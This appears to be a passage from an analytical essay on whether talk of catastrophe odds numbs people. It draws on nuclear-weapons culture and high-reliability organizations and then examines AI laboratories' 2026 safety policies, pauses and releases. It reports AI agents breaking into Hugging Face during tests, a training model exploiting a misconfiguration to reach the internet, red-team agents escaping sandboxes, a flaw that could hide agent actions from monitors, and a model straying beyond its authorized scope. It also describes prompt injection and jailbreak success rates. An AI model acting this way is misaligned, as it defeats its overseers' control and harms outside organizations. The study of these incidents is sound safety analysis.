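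Cohn also tried asking her questions in ordinary English. The analysts treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she went back to the jargon and found it had no word for peace. The nearest term was "strategic stability", which referred to numbers and types of weapons.

Cohn's fear had faded, though as far as one can tell from the article, she still thought the nuclear build-up was as dangerous as ever. Gusterson changed in a similar way, and by 2002 he had absorbed the scientists' ease and no longer had the bad dreams. But the Cold War had ended by then, which gave him a good reason to sleep better that Cohn did not have in 1985. Cohn's account is limited as evidence because she is one person describing herself. She also could not isolate the effect of the language, since the workshop came with luxurious rooms, a large fee and lecturers who recalled what they had told President Kennedy.

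### Does p(doom) work the same way?

Unlike the analysts' jargon, the word "doom" in p(doom) is blunt, and it covers everybody, including the speaker and his children. If talking about p(doom) makes people calmer, bland wording can't be the reason.

Other features match better. The term is short and slightly comic, and Cohn thought that people could work with a terrible idea, instead of rejecting it, because they could make fun of it. Choosing a number may also give a feeling of mastery. Someone who has settled on 10% rather than 15% has thought about the question and reached an answer, although the danger has not changed.

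The speaker's point of view may matter more. Cohn's analysts spoke as users of the weapons, while a person who says "my p(doom) is 10%" speaks as a forecaster. He doesn't mention who is creating the risk, which is odd if he is helping to create it. "I am helping to build something that I think has a 10% chance of killing everyone" contains the same number but is much harder to say casually.

Still, many people who quote a p(doom) have no part in building AI, and for them the forecaster's point of view is accurate. Numbers also help people notice disagreements, which the phrase "collateral damage" never did. Two colleagues who both call AI "very dangerous" may discover that one means 1% and the other 50%.

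The comparison with Cohn's analysts holds only if talking about p(doom) keeps people from asking other questions. Her experiment with plain English suggests a way to check. An observer could sit in on a laboratory's meetings and watch how people respond when somebody asks whether the company should be building the system at all. If they readily argue about the size of p(doom) but treat that question as naive, they have acquired something like the analysts' language.

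### Numbness as protection

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton offered another explanation for this kind of calm. In 1962 he interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, and many told him they had very quickly stopped feeling anything when surrounded by the dead and dying. He called the wider phenomenon "psychic numbing" and later applied it to people who live under a threat or help to create one. *The Climate Swerve*, a Truthdig review of one of his later books, also uses the term for a failure to feel appropriate emotions about climate change.

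Psychic numbing and habituation have different causes. Habituation comes from repetition, even of something as dull as a dialog box. In psychic numbing, people shut out a feeling because it would be unbearable, and they can do so the first time. The two therefore call for different remedies. A vivid account of mass death might restore concern in someone who has merely heard "10%" too often, but it could lead someone who is protecting himself to shut out even more.

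Lifton regarded the weapons designers' certainty that nobody would use their bombs as a form of denial. This diagnosis is hard to refute, because a frightened designer confirms that the work is frightening and a calm one can be said to be suppressing his fear. It would help to know whether the calm designers avoided reminders of what the bombs do, which would suggest denial rather than honest conviction. Gusterson has some evidence that they did. The designers called a bomb a "device" and described its victims as "carbonized" rather than burned to death, and most of the scientists he interviewed mentioned the effects on people only in passing. This slightly favours Lifton, but every trade has its jargon, and surgeons also speak coolly about bodies without usually being in denial about them.

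Lifton and Eric Markusen extended the argument in *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990). Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the Second World War, reviewed the book. In his review, *The genocidal mentality*, Bethe (1990) replied that politics had probably mattered most, because scientists had built the atomic bomb to beat Germany to it and the hydrogen bomb for fear that the Soviet Union would get one. Bethe was defending his own past, but he also knew it better than Lifton did. Decades after those bombs were built, a Los Alamos engineer gave Debra Rosenthal much the same reason, in an interview quoted in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence*. The engineer said that the Russians and the Chinese were "going full tilt", and that once she had got past that, she thought the work was okay.

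Fear of a rival explains why people start such work better than why they continue. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined only because of the German threat, left Los Alamos. Almost nobody else did, even after Germany surrendered the following May. The war with Japan was a new reason to stay, and some hoped the bomb would end it sooner. But in 1985 Rotblat recalled that his colleagues' most common reason had been scientific curiosity, which is a different explanation from both political motives and numbing.

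### Living next to a reactor

People who live beside a hazard have little control over it, so they are a better guide to the public than to AI researchers. From 2003 to 2008, Nick Pidgeon of Cardiff University and his colleagues studied residents near three British nuclear stations, Bradwell, Oldbury and Hinkley Point. According to Pidgeon's slides for the Foundation for Science and Technology (2011), the team conducted 82 long interviews in 2004 and 2007 and surveyed 1,326 people in 2008. To look for shared points of view, they also ran a "Q-study" in which 84 people ranked statements by how far they agreed with them.

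Many residents found the station familiar and unremarkable. Some compared its planned steam releases to a giant kettle, according to teaching material from the online course provider FutureLearn. But in *From the familiar to the extraordinary*, Parkhill, Pidgeon and colleagues (2010) found that residents also had moments of anxiety, when they suddenly saw the station as extraordinary.

These residents could still worry, though a pollster who called on an ordinary day would have missed their anxiety. The pattern is compatible with habituation, because a habituated response can return when something changes, but it also fits people who know about a danger and prefer not to dwell on it.

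The residents were also calm partly because they trusted the people running the stations. Pidgeon's slides list economic benefits and trust in local managers alongside familiarity, and World Nuclear News' *Nuclear seen as 'part of the landscape'* warned the industry that it could easily lose local support. Someone who is calm because he trusts the operator has a reason to be, and can change his mind if the operator lets him down. At Bradwell there was also less to fear, since the station had stopped generating electricity in 2002, two years before the first interviews.

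Lima, Barnett and Vala (2005), in *Risk Perception and Technological Development at a Societal Level*, compared countries instead of neighbourhoods. They used surveys from 25 countries in 2000 to examine how the environmental threat people saw in various technologies and activities varied with how common each was. People saw less risk where a technology was widespread and more where it was growing fast. Concern was greatest where a technology was uncommon but had recently spread quickly.

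Countries that fear nuclear power build fewer reactors, so lower fear in countries with many reactors may not mean that people have grown used to them. Lima and her colleagues also found that environmental awareness accounted for part of the pattern, so familiarity alone did not explain it. Their two results support opposite predictions for AI, which is already common in many countries and still spreading fast. People there might be growing either calmer or more alarmed.

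### Did people grow calm, or did the calm ones stay?

Suppose a weapons laboratory hires 100 people, half of them worried about the work and half calm. Each year 20% of the worried ones leave, but only 5% of the calm ones do. After five years about 16 worried employees and 39 calm ones remain, so 70% of the group is now calm, although nobody's attitude has changed. A researcher who compared this group with the latest recruits would find the longer-serving employees calmer, as habituation predicts. The same can happen in a village near a reactor if anxious families move away or never move in. A researcher can't use a survey taken at one time to distinguish habituation from the effect of who leaves or stays away, and neither can an anthropologist who arrives after most of the worried people have gone.

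*Nuclear Rites* contains signs of such sorting. Gusterson interviewed three scientists who had watched nuclear explosions above ground. One found the blast interesting, and another felt a heaviness that left him with lasting doubts. The third crouched in terror, wet himself, and eventually gave up weapons work. But worry didn't keep everyone from joining. A designer whom Gusterson called Sylvia, quoted on a McMaster University page, had an aunt who suffered radiation sickness after Hiroshima. Sylvia joined Livermore partly because big weapons frightened her and she wanted to see for herself.

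Others may never have worried. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, thought that most employees had taken the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and had hardly considered whether it was moral. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, quotes him from Gusterson's book. King had changed sides by then, so he may have judged his former colleagues too harshly.

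The best evidence that people change comes from the two observers, Cohn and Gusterson. Both arrived as frightened opponents of nuclear weapons and became calmer, which sorting cannot explain. Cohn adds that other newcomers had also stopped concentrating on the language. But two academics who chose to spend a year or more with people they liked are an unusual sample, and neither recorded their initial fear in a way that allows comparison with their fear at the end.

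### When talk of failure keeps people alert

Constant talk of disaster does not always dull people. If it did, aircraft carriers would have far more accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that could easily have had catastrophes but almost never did. They looked at US Navy carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which they called high-reliability organizations. Roberts counted an organization as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not.

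People in such places routinely talk about failure. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reviewed the case studies in 1999 and listed "preoccupation with failure" among five habits that kept people attentive. The others were reluctance to simplify, close attention to front-line work, an ability to recover from errors, and letting whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

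On an aircraft carrier, sailors walk along the flight deck in a line, looking for loose bolts that a jet engine could suck in. An officer grades every landing, so pilots soon learn when they have landed badly. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in 1987 that even the most junior sailor on deck was obliged to halt flight operations, without asking permission, if he saw a danger. Nobody punished him for a false alarm, and he often received public praise if he was right. Weick and Sutcliffe describe a seaman on the USS *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. Commanders diverted every aircraft in the air to bases on land until someone found it. The next day they held a ceremony to commend him.

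Civil aviation also protects people who report mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report errors confidentially to NASA, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it promptly.

When people in these organizations talk about failure, they therefore also have quick feedback, the authority to stop work, and a reward or at least some protection for speaking up. Students in the app store experiment had none of these.

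Carrier crews also differ in what they talk about. They discuss a missing tool, which somebody can go and look for, rather than the probability of losing the ship within ten years. Rochlin and his colleagues noticed that carriers constantly replace their crews. This turnover ought to make carriers less safe, but it also means that someone is always hearing the warnings for the first time, and the retraining it required seemed to stop procedures from going stale.

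It's hard to say how much talking about failure contributes. The feedback and the authority to stop might fully explain the good records, and people might talk about failure mainly because their superiors reward it. The Berkeley researchers had no comparison group of carriers with the same rules and less talk. They also chose organizations for their good records, while disaster histories select for failure. Other organizations may have had the same habits and failed anyway.

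The Navy also learned some of its caution from catastrophes. In 1967 a fire on the USS *Forrestal* killed 134 sailors and led to changes in training and firefighting across the fleet. An AI laboratory could learn from small failures this way, but not from human extinction.

### Sagan's objection

The political scientist Scott Sagan thought the Berkeley researchers were too optimistic. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he examined the US military's control of nuclear weapons, which looked like an ideal case for their theory. The forces were disciplined and well funded, had many backup systems, and had never set off a nuclear explosion by accident. But Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin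 the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them from taking off.

Some of the backups were themselves dangerous. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber circling there so its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. If one of the bombs had gone off, commanders could have mistaken the accident for an attack on the radar.

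A clean record is weak evidence of safety when there have been few opportunities for failure. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had been 6.4% a year, there would still have been a one in twenty chance of getting through 45 years without one. By the same reasoning, 10,000 aircraft carrier landings without a crash would put the risk per landing below about 0.03%. A carrier's crew can therefore find out fairly quickly whether their precautions work, but the people guarding nuclear weapons could not, and AI laboratories are in much the same position on extinction risk.

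Sagan also argued that organizations have reasons not to learn. Officers who reported a close call could damage their careers and embarrass their commanders, so they tended to play it down or blame someone junior. Strong discipline and group loyalty, which the Berkeley school considered strengths, could make this easier. La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan was attacking a straw man, since his group had never claimed that good organization could rule out accidents. That reply is fair, but it doesn't address Sagan's argument about learning. The commanders on the *Carl Vinson* lost an afternoon's flying because of the seaman's report, whereas an AI company may lose its lead over a rival if an employee reports that a new model is unsafe. A laboratory can talk about catastrophe every day and still make such a report very unwelcome.

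## What the laboratories' policies and decisions show

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, a set of rules that specify the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. They also date their revisions of these rules and announce many decisions to pause or release a model. An outsider can compare what a laboratory promised with what it did after a warning, much as the *Challenger* commission did with NASA's launch reviews. The laboratories' record reveals less than NASA's, though, because the companies decide what goes into it.

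### Four mechanisms at AI laboratories

In their September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms preceded the disasters they studied and that all four now operate at once in AI companies little more than a decade old.

Production pressure comes from competition among the laboratories and rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues argue that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to delay a model must show that it is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers had to with the shuttle. This is probably their most serious charge, but they support it weakly. Three of the four works they cite for it date from 2014 to 2018, years before Anthropic wrote its first safety framework, so those three can't document how a laboratory decides on releases now.

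False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. A company tests a model, releases it, sees no catastrophe and comes to trust both the model and the tests. It then accepts more risk with the next, more capable model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) could allow this. It says that most releases might need few new safeguards, and little new testing of safeguards, because OpenAI could reuse earlier ones. That is sensible for a minor update, but a safeguard that worked on last year's model may fail on one that is better at finding ways around it.

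On this account, structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate groups with different incentives. The people with the power to stop a release may therefore never read the report of a worrying test result. The main evidence offered is the public departures of safety researchers. These departures suggest that some insiders' warnings had no effect, but they don't show that the warnings failed to reach managers, who may have heard and rejected them.

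They think the weakening of outside oversight has perhaps gone the furthest of the four. The laboratories define, run and enforce their own tests, much as Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The expertise to judge frontier models also builds up inside the companies that make them, so outsiders fall further behind each year. But AI never had much outside oversight to begin with, and in 2026 the US government sometimes intervened forcefully. In June it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

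The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already used Vaughan's term in 2025 for a different problem. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison quotes Rehberger's argument that companies treat the output of AI models as reliable when it isn't. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads them may follow them. A company that lets a model act on what it reads may still go months without harm, and then drop human checks because "it worked last time".

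Rehberger writes about how companies use AI, while Barkett and colleagues write about how laboratories decide what to build and release. The two problems may soon overlap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If those models report no problems for a year, staff will be tempted to conclude that none occurred.

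### A test for learning and normalization

Barkett and colleagues concede that the departures, the revised policies and the gap between test scores and real safety fit normalization but also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions, and they do not claim to have proved that normalization is happening. They also concede that AI laboratories are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage, and that talking about safety is part of some companies' commercial identity. They reply that awareness does not prevent normalization if the organization's structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. Their reply matters a good deal for stated catastrophe odds, because a leader who keeps stating them is aware of the danger.

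They propose distinguishing learning from normalization by collecting every version of the laboratories' policies, coding the direction of each change, and comparing the dates of the changes with those of safety incidents and competitive events. If the laboratories are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen the danger thresholds. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, procedures should become more permissive, and clauses about rivals should become more entrenched.

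The timing half of this test is weaker than it looks because competitive events are common. If rivals released important models at random times, once every three weeks on average, about 76% of dates would fall within 30 days after a release. A policy change soon after a release would therefore be very weak evidence that the release prompted it. A rival's release can also provide safety information if the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected. The direction half is ambiguous because "qualifying" a threshold can mean weakening it, so two coders might score the same change in opposite ways.

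A leader who knowingly loosens a rule because rivals are ahead will produce the same pattern as one who has stopped noticing the danger. The first leader is either acting under constraint or is the amoral calculator whom Barkett and colleagues contrast with normalization. Their test could show that competition drives the changes without showing that anyone has grown numb. To show numbing, a researcher would also need to know the reasons people gave at the time and compare how strongly they reacted to successive warnings.

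The predictions are more useful when they are specific to a decision:

| Decision | Normalization predicts | Learning predicts | The laboratory's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | OpenAI invokes it readily and broadens it later | OpenAI keeps it hard to use | If a rival releases a dangerous model, OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk less |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Limits loosen as models approach them | Evidence shows that the limits were badly placed, and better ones replace them | Thresholds were ambiguous, governments were slow, and one company cannot meet the highest standards alone |
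| OpenAI's pause after the July 2026 incident | The same work resumes under much the same rules | The rules change before the work resumes | It needed time to meet its standards |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI interprets its threshold to suit the release | OpenAI delays until tests support the new safeguards | The safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| OpenAI's pause after the September 2026 incident | A weaker response than in July | A response at least as strong, relative to the harm | It used the pause to strengthen its defences |
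| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | The release goes ahead with an explanation of the test results | The model waits until it passes | It needs more time to meet its standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The bill turns current practice into the legal standard | The bill requires what the incidents taught | Government would be able to block dangerous releases |

### How the written rules changed

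When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that sentence, which came from an OpenAI summary that listed conditions immediately afterward. The framework itself requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system. OpenAI must also judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

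With those conditions the clause is defensible, because withholding a dangerous tool prevents less harm if criminals can already get a similar one elsewhere. But the least careful company then sets the minimum standard for the others, and OpenAI makes all of these judgments itself.

A less noticed passage may matter more. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of its leaders, decides whether to recommend a release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it did not attach the clause's conditions to this step. A rival's carelessness could therefore make an ordinary release look acceptable without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI didn't invoke it in either of its long statements about Astra in 2026, which counts slightly against normalization, although it may not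 have needed to.

Anthropic's policy changed more. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next danger level. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

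Anthropic (2026) explained that it made the change partly because its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show from those tests that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which said that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

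These reasons are mostly things Anthropic learned, and they are plausible. But Semafor reported that an executive had given TIME another reason, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Both explanations can be true. Anthropic could have fixed vague thresholds by writing clearer ones and kept the pledge, but that would not have helped if rivals would not stop, and dropping the pledge was then the natural response.

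The changes gave Anthropic more freedom to proceed but required it to explain itself more. It replaced a binding promise with public goals that it grades itself on, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, much as Barkett and colleagues would predict. It must also now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review it.

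Even so, this was unlike NASA's gradual acceptance of O-ring damage, because Anthropic rewrote its rule openly and before its models reached the highest levels. It also said that it could have defined the protections for those levels to make compliance easy, but rejected this because it would undermine the policy's purpose. A laboratory whose standards were drifting unnoticed would probably have chosen the easy definition. Constraint therefore explains the change much better than numbing does. The change could still be just as bad for safety, because the company is no longer bound by the limit it gave up.

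Researchers will soon have more policy revisions to classify. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions in the policy's first 29 months and then four more in less than five months, ending with version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. If most of these are small corrections, counting them all equally would obscure the one that removed the pledge.

### What the pauses changed

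In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

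The incident showed that OpenAI had been wrong about which work was riskiest. It had focused its monitoring on the frontier models its staff used and on major training runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and OpenAI had not been monitoring every run in which models used tools. This looks like false assurance, but it could also have been an honest misjudgment. Normalization of deviance would have involved earlier, smaller warnings that staff examined and accepted, and OpenAI's account mentions none.

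Some warnings may have gone unnoticed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that since July OpenAI has reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions. The dates of these actions, and of the first internal report on each, would be very informative. If staff knew about dozens of them before July and carried on, the case for normalization would be strong. If they found them only in the review, the company had poor monitoring but had not got used to warnings.

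OpenAI then changed its rules and now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on duty have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. At least on paper, uncertainty is now a reason to stop, whereas NASA treated it as a reason to go ahead on the night before the *Challenger* launch.

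The new measures didn't work perfectly. On 20 September, 23 days after the large training run restarted, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology site, says OpenAI urgently stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models. The stoppage lasted 11 days, until 1 October.

During that time OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI had restarted training in August with at least some such routes still open. It may have felt pressure to restart, or it may not have known how to find these routes until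 it had agents that could.

OpenAI's response to the second incident is the best available evidence against simple numbing. In September a model got limited internet access and OpenAI contained it, which was less serious than breaking into another company. Yet OpenAI stopped a wider range of work than it had during the two-week training pause, and later decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. People growing used to escapes would have done less the second time. However, two incidents are very few, and by September journalists and officials were watching the company closely. A strong response also helped its reputation, as the strategic explanation would predict.

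OpenAI has kept adding controls since it resumed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

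Less is publicly known about Anthropic's pause. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, as Anadolu Agency reported, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. Washington imposed the suspension in June, so it is little evidence of what Anthropic would have done by itself.

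Every voluntary training pause followed an actual escape or break-in, rather than a new argument, a worrying forecast or a rise in anybody's stated odds. Waiting for an incident is reasonable when a hazard usually causes small accidents before large ones, but not when the first serious accident might leave no chance to recover. Suppose each escape had a 2% chance of getting permanently out of hand. Over five escapes, a company would run a 9.6% risk of that outcome even if it responded impeccably after each one. It could avoid most of that risk only by acting on weaker signs, before anything escaped.

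### Releasing Astra and holding back its successor

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models better shows whether the company acts before visible harm, because the most important warnings came from its own tests. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of its framework. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

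In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development at this level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. By 18 August, OpenAI was continuing some training and testing of Astra under new security requirements, while keeping a significant amount of other Astra work paused. It said it would revise the framework later.

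On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It used the 2025 thresholds and mentioned no revision of the framework. AFP reported that the release began two days later. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections.

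OpenAI released a model that had crossed the Critical threshold, but it had never promised to withhold such a model. It had promised to protect one well enough first, and it did add protections. So although the release looks a lot like normalization, it differs from NASA's decision to waive its requirement for a backup seal and keep flying. The order of events is still troubling. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had defined its stricter security requirements over the preceding weeks, so it seems to have written much of the standard when the model that had to meet it already existed and rivals were developing their own models. Even sincere people in that position may set the standard at a level they can meet.

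The framework's wording makes such drift hard to detect. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI doesn't specify what probability of such harm is low enough. When it tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of getting past the refusals at least once in eight tries. OpenAI has other layers of defence, so this isn't the chance of a successful attack. But if the next Critical model refused 88% of requests, the framework wouldn't settle whether that was sufficient.

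OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what had happened at Hugging Face. It took the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity test and planted tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Laboratories should learn from incidents in this way. But OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorized scope, and then built the test around a known incident. The result shows that Astra handles that kind of situation, and is weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought of yet.

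On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. According to Reuters' account of that report, the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Four weeks before the report, OpenAI had praised Astra for reliably staying within scope. In November OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

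Of all the decisions in 2026, this one fits normalization worst. OpenAI gave up a planned release after a warning from a test, before the model had harmed any outsider. The timing weakens the evidence somewhat, because OpenAI made the decision within weeks of two embarrassing escapes, when a third would have been very damaging. It therefore doesn't show what the company would do after a quiet year. OpenAI also kept selling in this field. It announced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work, on 5 November, according to the list of posts on its *Safety* page. If OpenAI's caution depends on how recent the escapes are, it should fade with time, and the company might release a model with results like GPT-6.1 Astra's in 2028.

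### Who can stop a release

Barkett and colleagues say more rules are unlikely to be enough, because normalization works through people who follow rules. They would instead give a laboratory's safety staff a separate line of reporting and the authority to stop a release, which managers who want to ship could not override. They would also require positive evidence of safety before a model moved to each new stage.

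OpenAI has adopted much of the second remedy but not the first. Its new reviews put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, and it now asks for "safety cases", structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. But under the 2025 framework the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The leaders who answer for the company's revenue can reject them and release a model, which is roughly the power that Thiokol's managers used. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

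The US Navy has a stronger gate for its submarines. *Reflections on safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website by a former spacecraft test engineer, describes SUBSAFE, the programme that certifies their hulls. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since it founded the programme in 1963, but in 1968 it lost the *Scorpion*, which it had sent to sea uncertified because of schedule pressure. The comparison makes certification look somewhat more reliable than it would be for AI, since a hull obeys known physics and an inspector can check it against a fixed standard. AI laboratories don't yet have a test that would justify that much confidence in a certificate.

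Outside evaluators could at least see what a laboratory would rather not publish. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that companies embed third-party evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress and cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding evaluators and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Companies that had learned from the summer's incidents would be expected to make such an offer, whereas companies that had normalized them would be more likely to regard their existing checks as adequate. The flaws that METR and Redwood found also suggest that evaluators with good access would be useful.

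Offering access is easier for a company, though, than dealing with what evaluators may find. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who have access without needing the company's cooperation, are funded from elsewhere and can publish freely. A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can later restrict what they see. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory for years may also come to share its view of what is normal, as Carol Cohn did among the nuclear strategists. Replacing them regularly would reduce this danger, but it would also remove people who know where to look.

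In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, which gave it a chance to propose something stronger. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, but only with a judge's approval. CNA adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The laboratories could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition removes the most direct incentive to approve a model, but an evaluator who wants another contract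 still has a reason to please the laboratory.

Critics thought the draft was too weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft would arguably make it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market, and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. The draft would bar every department except Commerce from suspending a model, only months after the federal government had forced Anthropic to suspend its own. It would also override some state laws. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so whether it has changed its position depends on whether the draft counts as a strong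 law.

By 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The first draft can be explained without normalization. A company that fully recognized the danger would still have commercial reasons to prefer a mild law, and it could also have thought that a divided Congress would pass nothing stronger.

The word "imminent" deserves more attention than the critics' dispute over motives. In September Amodei warned that AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. The 25% risk he had stated a year earlier had no deadline. A judge might well find that neither statement described an imminent risk from one particular model. If so, a laboratory could fully believe its leader's odds, tell the court so, and still release the model.

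## What people inside the laboratories say

Published policies and pauses show little about how the people behind them felt. Employees can describe those feelings, and many did in 2026, usually while resigning. Their testimony is relevant to numbing if they report that a fear has faded, or that their laboratory now accepts what it used to treat as a warning. Much of what they report is disagreement with their employer about how big the risk is or what to do about it, which can last for years without anyone growing numb.

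### A safety culture that stood still

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

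Robinson criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. In an NPR interview, published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots, but that agents acting in the world needed much more rigour than models had needed even a few months earlier. He wanted laboratories to run like airports or nuclear plants, where a mechanic who has slept badly can make a mistake without causing a disaster. In extracts quoted by the newsletter thezvi, he said that, as far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

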